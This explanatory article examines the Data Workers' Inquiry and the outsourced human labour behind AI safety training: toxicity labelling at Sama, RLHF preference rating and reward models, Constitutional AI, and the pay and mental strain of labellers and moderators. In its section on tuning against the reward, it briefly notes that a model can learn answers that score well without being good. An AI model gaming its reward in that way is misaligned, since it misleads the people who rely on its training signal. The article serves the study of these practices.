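# The Data Workers' Inquiry and the Human Labor Behind RLHF and AI Safety Training

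## What the Inquiry is and where human labels enter safety training

The Data Workers' Inquiry is a research project in which people who label, rate and moderate data for technology companies investigate their own workplaces and publish the results. According to its page *The Team*, three institutions run it: the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent institute under the computer scientist Timnit Gebru; the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin; and the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin). Milagros Miceli, a sociologist and computer scientist who holds a post at all three, leads the project. The project is relevant to AI safety because developers teach chat models to avoid harmful answers partly by collecting human judgments. Somebody reads a passage and marks it as a threat, or reads two answers and picks the better one, and developers use thousands of these decisions to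 shape a model's behavior in training. Outsourced workers make many of these decisions.

Data work is the human labor of producing, labeling, moderating and checking data for AI systems. The Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* lists transcription, image description, sorting texts by topic or tone, checking a system's output, and impersonating an AI system where the software fails. Some data workers are employed by outsourcing firms, such as Sama or the Canadian company Telus Digital, to carry out contracts for technology companies. Others get tasks through labor platforms, which are websites such as Remotasks or Outlier that treat them as freelancers. Workers care about this difference. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the project's method, describes a group of platform labelers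 who set themselves apart from content moderators, who in their view had better labor protection.

The project is modeled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx published in a French socialist journal in April 1880. Marx wrote in *A Workers' Inquiry* that workers "alone can describe with full knowledge" the misfortunes they suffer. Notes from Below's *Karl Marx's Workers' Inquiry* reports that 25,000 copies were distributed. Some of the hundred questions are still relevant. Questions 60 and 61 ask whether the employer pays wages directly or through contractors, and on what terms, which is close to the first thing one would ask an employee of an outsourcing firm today. Others, about oil lamps and furnaces, are dated. In *Rethinking the Inquiry*, Salim Wagner, one of the organizers, describes how the team cut the list to 20 open questions and added new ones on mental health and management by algorithm.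 The participants found the new list of little help. One pointed out that asking colleagues about their salaries was redundant because everyone earned roughly the same. For later inquiries, the organizers offered the 20 questions only as a starting point and encouraged people to write their own.

The first phase ran from 2023 to 2025. Miceli and colleagues count 25 data workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany, who produced 21 works: zines, comics, podcasts, animated videos, documentaries and written reports. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Workers' Inquiry*, however, dates the project from August 2023 to November 2024, and the project's home page gives totals of 19 data workers and nine countries above a list of some two dozen inquiries. The site has grown piecemeal, so the paper's figures are safer for the first phase. New work still appears. In December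 2026 the journalist Ingo Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reported on a new contribution from Chile by a woman who films her housework so that developers can train robots on the recordings.

### From recruitment to publication

An inquiry has four steps, though the organizers say they overlap in practice. The first is recruitment, which drew on contacts Miceli had built over years of earlier research. Every candidate had to be a data worker, on a platform or at an outsourcing firm, and had to be involved in organizing workers at some level. The team also looked for people from a range of countries and workplaces. It held exploratory interviews, sometimes with several colleagues from one company together, and then discussed contracts, timelines and risks with each recruit.

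The project paid data workers to lead investigations of their own workplaces and called them "community researchers". They earned 35 euros an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work, or 1,750 to 2,450 euros each, over two to three months (the website says two to four). Miceli and colleagues chose this rate because it matches what an entry-level researcher earns at a German academic institution and was the most they could afford. Miceli told Dachwitz in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories* that data workers in Kenya earn as little as two dollars an hour.

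The second step is training and the inquiry itself. The organizers teach research methods and data management in group sessions and pair each community researcher with an adviser from the team, matched by language and existing trust. The community researcher chooses a question, then interviews or surveys co-workers or holds group discussions with them. Each community researcher manages a budget for their inquiry and can use it to pay interviewees, illustrators or a camera operator. The team also offers counseling. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli (2025) writes that she brought in a trauma therapist only after noticing that the work was retraumatizing some of the people doing it, and that she wished she had done so earlier.

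In the third step, the community researchers analyze their material and choose a format. Those who want anonymity get pseudonyms, blurred images or distorted voices. Lawyers in each author's jurisdiction review every piece before publication to protect the workers from legal liability.

The last stage is publication and follow-up. The authors own their works, which appear in an online repository under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse them with credit. One aim of the license is to let journalists and teachers quote a podcast or zine without asking its author for another interview, an experience many workers find exploitative or retraumatizing. The organizers also support any action the authors want to take based on their findings, including testimony at the European Parliament.

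### The accounts as evidence

This procedure yields insider testimony with some corroboration. Miceli argued to Dachwitz that a moderator who interviews fellow moderators knows what to ask and has their trust from the start. She said that even after about a hundred interviews of her own, she could not know how it feels to depend on this work. Most inquiries also draw on several colleagues, which gives them more weight than a single complaint. When several people at one firm independently describe the same quota or unpaid hours, there is good reason to believe that the practice exists and works as they describe.

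The project's 21 works cannot show how common the practice is across the industry, and the organizers do not try to estimate it. They recruited people who were already organizing, and preferred those with the experience and networks to handle the risks. That was a sensible way to protect participants, but people join unions and workers' councils because something is wrong, so the accounts probably lean towards bad workplaces and towards workers who have thought hard about what is bad in them. Contented data workers, if there are many, would hardly appear.

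Nondisclosure agreements limit the evidence further. Many community researchers have signed one, and those who breach it can lose their income or, if they are migrants, their visa. Miceli mentioned a moderator at Telus in Essen who suffered retaliation after testifying in the German parliament. Salim Wagner reports that nearly a third of the community researchers remained anonymous. A group of moderators in Germany named both Telus and its client Meta in their podcast, but they used pseudonyms, altered their voices, and spoke German so that their accents in English would not identify them. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan platform worker, published under her own name but did not name the platforms or their clients. According to Miceli, most authors named both themselves and their companies. When either name is missing, outsiders cannot easily check the story against the company's version.

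Even an author who wants to name the client may not know who it is. The sociologist Julián Posada found that most of the Venezuelan platform workers he studied didn't know who they were working for or what the work was for, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). Readers can therefore seldom tie an account in the Inquiry to a particular model. Research that draws on other evidence has a better chance of making that link. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) combines interviews with 38 workers with analyses of web traffic and the instructions workers received. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), the reporter Perrigo could connect a labeling project at Sama to ChatGPT because he had internal documents and OpenAI confirmed the connection.

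The organizers' views may also have influenced the accounts. They are open about their politics. Their method is Marxist in origin, and they want it to help workers organize. They also shaped some of the texts. Miceli writes that every suggested edit felt like a small betrayal, and after the first participants complained of too little direction, the team began to propose interview questions and guide the writing more closely. But participants chose their own topics and had the final say. At least one openly favored neoliberal economic policies and criticized socialism, which made the organizers uncomfortable, but they did not exclude that person. It is sensible to trust the descriptions of tasks, pay and rules more than the general statements about the industry.

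### How human labels enter safety training

A language model starts out with none of these judgments. It learns to predict the next fragment of text from the internet rather than to answer users helpfully and safely, and a model with only this training will reproduce slurs, threats and false claims along with everything else. Developers correct this in several ways, and human labels enter at three points: in a classifier that detects harmful text, in example answers, and in comparisons between answers. OpenAI described its methods in two 2022 papers, which remain a clear account of the basic steps.

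Toxicity labeling means sorting texts or images into categories of harmful content. The labels are used to train a classifier, a program that assigns these categories automatically. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier built for OpenAI with eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the most severe forms of the first three. Outside annotators applied the labels following written instructions, and OpenAI's auditors checked samples of their work. When auditors and annotators disagreed, the team discussed the case and made the instructions more precise. The team wanted to leave as little as possible to annotators' judgment, because vague rules led to inconsistent labels, which made the classifier less reliable.

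Harmful text is rare. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. An annotator reading at random would go through thousands of harmless passages to find one useful example. The team therefore used an early version of the classifier to select texts for labeling: some at random, some it scored as probably harmful, and some with scores near 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. In their experiment, about 40% of the texts selected this way received at least one harmful label, against 3.4% of a random sample. This saves the developer a lot of money, but it also means that annotators read text roughly twelve times as dense in harmful material as ordinary traffic.

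The human labels greatly improved the classifier. The team first trained it on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 artificial ones. After they added 60,000 labeled samples from real use, its detection score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.086 to 0.621 for self-harm and from 0.551 to 0.843 for hate. Developers can use such a classifier to screen what users type and what the model answers, and to remove harmful passages from the data on which they train later models. OpenAI told Perrigo that the labels from Sama served both purposes.

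People often confuse content moderation with toxicity labeling. Content moderators decide whether users' posts break a social media platform's rules, and they may see the same kinds of material as toxicity labelers and apply similar categories. But a moderator's decision determines whether a post stays up. It becomes training data for a detector only if the company also uses it that way, as some do for hate speech, and even then the detector may serve the platform and have nothing to do with a chat model. Miceli and her colleagues count moderation as data work because these decisions can become training data. Moderators in Germany insisted on being called data workers, while some in Kenya preferred to call themselves tech workers.

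**Example answers.** The other two uses of human labels belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters are predicted to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They tested candidates on, among other skills, recognizing potentially harmful output. The contractors wrote example answers to users' requests. At first they also wrote many of the requests, because few customers were yet giving the model instructions. The researchers then trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests in this first round.

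**Preference ratings.** In preference rating, people compare or score a model's answers so that training can favor the better ones. Recognizing a better answer is easier than writing one, which is slow. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so one sitting produced a lot of data. The team used rankings on about 33,000 requests to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It reads a request and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.

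The meaning of that number comes from the comparisons. The difference between the rewards of two answers, r_A − r_B, stands for the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A to B. Solving for the probability gives the standard formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If both answers have the same reward, the predicted chance that A wins is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it.

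Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Picking B also leads to a larger adjustment, which moves the two rewards towards each other. The procedure doesn't check whether the rater was right, so a hurried or confused choice affects the rewards as much as a careful one, and only other comparisons can outweigh it.

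People disagree even with training and detailed instructions. Pairs of InstructGPT contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings it was trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of contractors whose ratings were not in its training data with just under 70%, so it had learned something more general than the preferences of a few individuals.

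**Tuning against the reward.** In the last step, the model answers new requests, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The 31,000 requests in this round had no human labels. The reward model applies its approximation of the raters' judgment to answers the raters never read. Because that approximation is imperfect, a model trained enough on its scores can learn to give answers that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting a penalty from the score when the model strayed too far from the earlier model trained on the written examples.

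Contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. The gain in safety was smaller. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias. The instructions may partly explain this. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Preference rating therefore makes a model safer to the extent that someone asks the raters to reward safety. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned mostly the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, not "human values" in any broader sense. Some developers have since handed part of the rating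 to AI feedback, in which a model rates or critiques answers according to written principles. People still do this work, though, and Dachwitz's December 2026 report lists feedback on models among data workers' ordinary tasks.

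## What workers report about toxicity labeling, preference rating and moderation

### Toxicity labeling

Toxicity labeling has the best-documented link to a particular chat model, though most of the documentation comes from outside the Inquiry. Two community researchers publicly linked to ChatGPT, Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi, worked at Sama in Nairobi. Mathenge spent two years there as an annotator and team leader. His documentary, *Data Workers Organizing* (2024), features Okinyi and two other former colleagues, and covers conditions at the firm and the founding of the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Mathenge does not mention OpenAI in his introduction to the film, but Mozilla presents him in a podcast description as a contractor who trained ChatGPT in Kenya. Okinyi's biography on the Inquiry's website credits him with a crucial role in training ChatGPT during its development,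 but *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) is about a different company, a labor platform.

Perrigo's investigation in TIME is still the main source on the daily work of the OpenAI project. He read hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project and wanted to remain anonymous. OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages in November 2021. It had signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided roughly three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

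Their labels trained a detector of harmful text and were not preference ratings. Perrigo's account does not describe these workers choosing between a model's answers. Their work made ChatGPT safer, but on the published evidence it is a mistake to call them ChatGPT's RLHF raters.

Workers and Sama disagree about the workload. Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Without breaks, a labeler would have just over two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and most people need around four minutes to read 1,000 words. At the highest figure, a labeler would therefore have to skim the longest texts, but at Sama's figure there would be time to read and think about them. Three of the four people Perrigo interviewed gave the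 higher range, but he doesn't attribute it to the documents, so the dispute remains unresolved. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets, which, if right, means any quota was Sama's own.

Perrigo and Sama differ mainly on the top of the pay range. Perrigo reports take-home wages of $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax. Most workers were junior labelers, who, according to three employees, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculates that this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, so for junior labelers the two accounts may differ by as little as a few cents. Only the senior labelers who checked their work could reach $2, and Sama declined to say which jobs paid $3.74. Kenya had no universal minimum wage at the time, but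 the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, between six and nine times what the labelers took home. Sama replied that this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. The difference between the rate and the labelers' take-home pay therefore doesn't show how much profit Sama made.

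All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse. They called the counseling rare and unhelpful, and blamed the pressure to produce. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama called the claim about group sessions incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Both accounts may be partly true, since a supervisor or a quota can keep workers from sessions they are entitled to, but they conflict on whether managers refused requests.

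One case in the documents shows the judgment that labeling required. In early March 2022, a labeler had to classify an erotic story from the internet in which a character clearly does not consent to sex at first but later seems to take part willingly. The labeler asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label the passage as sexual violence. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

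The answer depends on whether the category applies to any part of a passage or to the passage as a whole, which she could not settle herself. If one part depicting sex without consent is enough, the label applies. If the whole passage is judged, the later part counts too, and a labeler who gives it weight is in effect treating later participation as consent. A detector trained on many such decisions could learn to let through stories in which the victim appears to give in. The developer is supposed to set the rule and the labeler to apply it, but when no reply comes, a labeler earning less than $2 an hour has to do both.

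By then Sama was already winding the project down, having canceled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. There are two explanations for this. Sama cites a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It says OpenAI's instructions did not mention illegal categories until after the work had started. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI says there was a miscommunication, that it never wanted such material, and that it did not open the files in question. The four employees said their managers had instead cited TIME's February 14 exposé of conditions among Sama's Facebook moderators. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive messaged senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. Both reasons may have played a part.

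One labeler recalled that when the work ended, managers told the labelers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content, and they replied that the work was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs.

### Preference rating and example answers

Published research gives some idea of who the early preference raters were. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Anthropic's 2022 paper on RLHF relied largely on crowdworkers in the United States. Neither group much resembles the teams at Sama in Nairobi. Both papers are too old to show who rates answers in 2026.

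AlgorithmWatch's more recent *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for the labor platform Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all of them helped to train language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating outputs. Evaluating outputs may include preference rating, but it can also mean checking a single answer for errors.

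Among the Inquiry's works, *Behind the Face of AI*, a comic from France, comes closest to this part of training. In it, Clara and B (2026) describe working for a large social media company through Outlier, which Scale AI owns. They receive real, anonymized conversations between users and a chatbot. The users don't know that anyone else is reading them. Clara and B analyze each conversation, then write the next reply as if they were the model. The company uses the reply as an example of what a qualified person would have answered.

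These are example answers, not comparisons between answers. The work also requires different skills. Clara and B list research, critical thinking, creative writing, proofreading and formatting, and they consider the job intellectually demanding. Outlier's advertising presents it as a great way to earn money from home and, above all, as a chance for qualified bilingual people to see their skills valued. The advertised pay is 25 dollars an hour, more than twelve times what Perrigo found senior labelers at Sama could earn. Clara and B complain instead about an impossible pace and about rules that keep changing and flatten the personal style the platform hired them for. If they still write well, they risk being accused of cheating, often of having used AI to draft the reply. Both say that nearly a year of this has damaged their mental health and self-esteem.

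This account says very little directly about safety training. Clara and B say their replies are meant to improve the model's thinking and make it sound more human, and they do not mention harmful requests. Examples of this kind can teach a model to refuse politely or to respond well to somebody in distress, but only if the selected conversations include such cases. The comic also dramatizes the work. They acknowledge that the story ends very darkly, but insist that the character's distress is close to what they and others experience. Their written description is better evidence of what the job consists of.

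Okinyi's interviews with Kenyan workers on Remotasks, which also belongs to Scale AI, deal mainly with lost money. In December 2023 AirTM, the service that handled the workers' pay, told them it was investigating income from Remotasks. It later froze their accounts, saying the funds had been improperly obtained, and returned the money to Remotasks. On March 9, 2024, Remotasks closed the workers' accounts for good. One man could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend, and another had no money for his sick child's medical bills. The workers deny any wrongdoing and want the funds back.

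Okinyi writes much less about the tasks. One interviewee talks about the lack of mental health support for people who review graphic content, and another about pay that varied with a worker's location. Okinyi also mentions unfair AI systems that graded workers' output. Reviewing graphic content could mean toxicity labeling, content moderation or something else, depending on what the client did with the results. In presenting their inquiries, neither he nor Clara and B describe choosing between a model's answers.

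Scale AI supplied some of the InstructGPT contractors and owns both platforms. This does not show that the Kenyans on Remotasks rated answers for OpenAI, because a large data company serves many clients with many kinds of tasks. The Inquiry provides a good deal of information about how the platforms treat people who train language models, but much less about preference rating itself.

Michael Asia also wrote as though he were an AI system, but not for safety training. *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) is his testimony as a former chat moderator and data worker who supplied the emotional side of conversations that users thought they were having with a machine. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that he annotated pornography by day and then posed as AI sex bots, switching between personas. The task sounds like Clara and B's, but their replies go into a set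 of examples, while his went to the person on the other side of the chat. Even if an operator kept such chats to train a companion bot, they would be examples of intimate conversation, not judgments about harm. His pornography annotation is harder to classify. It would count as toxicity labeling if the labels helped train a filter, but websites also need labels to sort videos for their viewers.

### Content moderation

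*The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024) compares content moderators to police officers of the internet. Ranta explains that automated systems catch a large share of violations and that people take over where the software does not understand a language or fails to spot a problem. Her zine collects the stories of migrant women from South Africa, Uganda and Namibia, herself included, who moderated for Meta at Sama in Nairobi. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) covers the same workplace. Gebrekidan joined Sama in March 2021 and drew on her own experience and on interviews and questionnaires with more than 15 former colleagues.

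Meta's software gave moderators posts one at a time as "tickets" and tracked their speed and accuracy. One moderator told Gebrekidan that she had 50 seconds for each. At that rate, a moderator who logged eight hours of reviewing in a day, with tickets always waiting, would make 576 decisions. Sama paid a taxable $100 bonus every three months, which moderators lost if their accuracy fell below 90%. They had one hour in total for breakfast, lunch and the toilet, and a 20-minute "wellness break" twice a week, which they had to request in a group chat. Gebrekidan reports that basic pay was $1.50 an hour, and that Sama raised it after TIME's February 2022 article but also cut the wellness breaks, which the moderators saw as retaliation.

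Several people in both works say recruiters misled them. Some expected to work in a call center. Others were told only vaguely that they would help keep the internet safe, then trained for three weeks on much milder material than they later had to watch. Gebrekidan's interviewees report insomnia, panic attacks, depression and dependence on alcohol or medication. These accounts are self-reported and have no comparison group, so they don't establish how many moderators fell ill or how much of the illness the job caused. Some interviewees had also fled a war before they arrived, which may have contributed to their symptoms.

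The moderators' complaints about counseling carry more weight because they match those of the OpenAI labelers. Gebrekidan writes that the moderators worked in a secluded office behind the main building where Sama's labelers worked. The two groups worked on different projects and spoke to different interviewers, but both described support that was nominally available and didn't help. The moderators also called the counselors indiscreet and unqualified, which conflicts with Sama's statement to Perrigo about licensed therapists.

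Much of Ranta's zine is more about employment than moderation. After her sister died, she asked to move to a different stream of content, but her supervisors refused because her team needed the hours. One mother had to work nights and leave her five-month-old baby with a nanny she barely knew. Another woman says that after a colleague raped her, managers insisted on handling the matter internally. These accounts are relevant to judging Sama as an employer, but they contain almost nothing about how a moderation decision might end up in an AI system.

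The moderators in Germany have more legal protection but some of the same complaints. In *From Data Workers to Data Workers*, a podcast about Telus in Essen, Lais, Layla and Omar say they deal with suicide, self-harm and child abuse every day. They say their wages do not make up for the strain and they have few days of holiday to recover. Many of their colleagues have residence permits tied to the job, so complaining is risky. Their most distinctive demand is that the state recognize content moderation as an occupation. Omar, who has worked at Telus since 2017, argues that without recognition his years there will look like a gap in his CV, and that recognition would let moderators ask for better pay and more than the minimum holiday.

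Gebrekidan makes the clearest claim about AI training. She writes that Meta had its moderators for Ethiopia annotate posts as well as remove them, and used their decisions to train and improve its automated moderation, which could not yet recognize hate speech in the local languages on its own. This is plausible because human examples help most in languages the software handles badly. Perrigo also notes that Facebook had already built detectors from labeled examples and that OpenAI copied the approach. But Gebrekidan cites no internal document, and moderators see their queue of tickets, not what the company later does with their decisions.

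Her account also describes how the team reached those decisions. Policy staff in Dublin sent the rules, and the moderators met every two weeks to discuss posts they had disagreed on. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which began in November 2020, Sama ran its Amharic and Tigrinya moderators as a single team of around 38 people, although the two language groups came from opposing sides. Gebrekidan's group of eight Tigrinya speakers started in March 2021. The moderators argued over what counted as hate speech, and Sama's managers could not resolve some of the disputes. If Meta trained a detector on the team's decisions, its training data included the outcomes of these arguments.

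Even then, the decisions would not be RLHF data, because moderators judge posts written by people and a reward model is trained on judgments of a model's answers. Meta or another company could choose to connect moderation to model training, for instance by running a hate speech detector over a chatbot's answers or using it to clean a new model's training text, but Gebrekidan does not report that Meta did.

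## Whether safety training depends on precarious labor

Critics of the AI industry argue that the technology depends on underpaid and insecure workers. Applied to safety training, their argument has three premises. The first is that developers need human judgments to make a model safe. The second is that many of those judgments come from people in precarious work, meaning work with low or uncertain pay, little job security and little power to refuse tasks or complain. The third is that developers can afford so many judgments only when workers are paid little and cannot bargain.

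The best-known version of this argument is Williams, Miceli and Gebru's *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which traces the use of precarious labor back to ImageNet, a collection of labeled images released in 2009. ImageNet's makers used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that splits large jobs into tiny paid tasks, so that a thousand strangers could label a million images for a few cents a task. Williams, Miceli and Gebru write that companies now make sure to hire refugees, prisoners and others with few options, often through outside firms, and that these workers cannot afford to lose their jobs by objecting. Miceli and colleagues go a little further and describe hiring from vulnerable groups as a way to "ensure dependency". Rani, Gobel and Dhir's *Development of AI* (2024) argues only that AI needs human judgment and gets it from people in precarious conditions.

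The 2022 essay by Williams and colleagues was not written with safety training in mind. It came out shortly before ChatGPT, does not discuss RLHF, and covers delivery drivers and warehouse staff as well as labelers. Williams and colleagues also hoped that ending the exploitation would slow the spread of harmful systems. But if fair wages would make labels scarcer, that would include the labels that teach a model to avoid harm.

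### Whether models can do the judging

Developers need fewer human judgments about harm than they did when OpenAI trained InstructGPT. In December 2022 Anthropic published a paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model does most of this judging.

The method starts with a model that human raters have already helped make useful but that has not learned to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers gave it requests meant to provoke harmful answers. They then prompted it to criticize each answer using a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. After several rounds of this, they trained a second model to imitate the rewritten answers.

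Next, the second model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A judge model read both answers and a principle, then picked the better answer in a multiple-choice format. The probability it gave to each option became the label, for instance 0.8 for one answer and 0.2 for the other. The rest was ordinary RLHF, in which the researchers trained a reward model on the labels and tuned the chat model against it.

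People still did a lot of the work. The reward model was trained on roughly 183,000 comparisons of harmfulness made by the judge and roughly 135,000 comparisons of helpfulness made by humans. People had also written about 42,000 of the harmful requests, and crowdworkers compared the finished models. The method removed the need for a person to read two answers to a harmful request and label the less harmful one, which is the part of preference rating most likely to resemble the labeling at Sama.

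Critics can reply that human labels shaped the judge too. In one version of Constitutional AI, the judge was the helpful model, which had learned from human ratings. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has interviewed data workers in some 30 countries, told AFP reporter Rojas that new generative models will need human-verified data for as long as they learn automatically (*Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data remains central to safety training, and that a model replacing human evaluators still depends on sound human ratings.

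The reply is right about where the judge's standards come from, but it doesn't show that developers need a constant supply of new labels. Once built, a judge can label any number of answers, and developers can reuse old ratings. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking labels that a model proposes. With millions of items, people can check only samples, and they tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. Safety training therefore still needs human judgment, but less of it for each answer, and a mistake in that judgment can affect more answers.

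### Who rates answers, and on what terms

AlgorithmWatch found at least one clear case of preference rating on insecure terms. A worker in India said that Outlier had them compare two models' answers to the same prompt. They worked about five hours a day for around three days and earned about $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended their account for an alleged policy breach and, according to the worker, paid nothing. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about wage theft.

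Other contractors for Outlier and its competitors had to flag violent or otherwise inappropriate answers. According to Rojas, workers say in lawsuits against Scale AI that they had to talk to a chatbot about topics such as how to poison someone. Scale AI says it warns people about such topics in advance and lets them stop at any time. These accounts show that people on insecure terms make some of the judgments that go into safety training, but not what share.

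Labelers' pay now varies widely. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes labelers who work on large general datasets from experts who work on specialized ones, and says the general work has been more common so far. Rojas found Outlier advertising $30 to $50 an hour in 2025 for people who knew biology, Malay, or computer coding in Spanish. Remotasks, which has the same owner, paid around one US cent for tasks that could take hours. Scale AI says its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage everywhere it operates. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its suppliers to pay labelers at least $16 an hour.

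Advertised rates leave out unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch describes a man in Brighton who joined Outlier in December 2024 for $15 an hour. He spent 36 hours on paid tasks and 12 on unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour, below the British minimum wage. Counting all their unpaid time, other Outlier workers estimated that they made about $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. These are rough personal estimates from one worker in each country, but a 2022 study cited by AlgorithmWatch also found that about a third of platform workers' time in the Global South was unpaid. An expert on $30 an hour who lost a third of their time would still make $20. That is decent money in many countries, so the people who train chat models are no longer all poorly paid.

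Specialists have escaped the low pay of precarious work, at least while tasks last, but not its insecurity. Outlier does not guarantee any work in its terms. Contractors there dread the "empty queue", and one in Portugal said that some people stay up all night to grab tasks as they appear. Mira Wallis, a migration researcher in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that the work "can stop the next day" if the AI company no longer needs these workers. Some value the arrangement. One contractor liked deciding when, how and for how long to work, and a woman who listed all the drawbacks to Wallis ended by saying that she knew she was free. But the freedom to choose one's hours is of limited use when there are no tasks.

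### Whether the labels would be affordable on better terms

A rough calculation from published figures suggests that OpenAI could have afforded safety labels without low wages. Its contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, which at $12.50 an hour would buy 16,000 hours of work. If the labelers had taken home $15 an hour instead of about $1.50, those hours would have cost another $216,000. OpenAI's bill would have roughly doubled, but it would still have been small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

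The rankings for InstructGPT give a similar result. If each of the 33,000 requests used to train the reward model took a contractor half an hour, which is probably an overestimate, and the contractor earned $50 an hour, the total would be $825,000. Both projects are from 2021 and 2022, and developers may buy far more labels now. Even so, it is hard to believe that early safety training was possible only at Nairobi wages. The argument for dependence on low wages is stronger for the work Williams and colleagues start from, in which people label images by the million and a few cents more per image add up.

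The industry more likely relies on workers' weak bargaining power. The Dutch research organization SOMO found that Amazon appears to use 18 outside suppliers of data work, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. A client with that many suppliers can move a project elsewhere if workers at one firm ask for more, though these numbers alone don't show that any client has done so.

Secrecy has a similar effect. In Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South Are “the Secret Ingredient of AI Itself”* (2026), Casilli said that companies stop data workers from discussing their tasks with each other. Developers say this protects trade secrets and keeps workers from coordinating their answers, which would bias the data. Casilli thinks it also keeps workers from discovering their common interests. The worry about bias is reasonable, since ratings are more informative when people make them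 independently. But workers can rate independently and still discuss pay, as long as they don't discuss an item before rating it.

So the third premise holds, but in a weaker form than originally stated. Companies benefit from a workforce they can dismiss at short notice, and they pay very little where they can, but they could buy safety labels on terms that are better for workers.

### Two much-repeated figures

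Critics often cite two numbers to show how much AI depends on data workers. Neither measures what people use it for.

Miceli and colleagues write that data workers' tasks account for around 80% of the hours spent on AI development, citing a 2019 report by the consultancy Cognilytica. Cognilytica's *AI Data Engineering Lifecycle Checklist* (2020), which draws on the report's 2020 edition, gives over 80% as the share of time most AI projects spend on all data preparation and engineering. That includes labeling, but also finding data, moving it out of company databases, cleaning and reformatting it, and controlling access to it. A company's own engineers do much of this work. The estimate came from Cognilytica's dealings with businesses and agencies that were building their own systems, years before ChatGPT.

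Even within labeling, outside services accounted for about a sixth of spending in 2018, by Cognilytica's estimates. TechTarget's *Data preparation for machine learning still requires humans* reports that Cognilytica put companies' spending on internal labeling at over $750 million and the market for outside services at $150 million.

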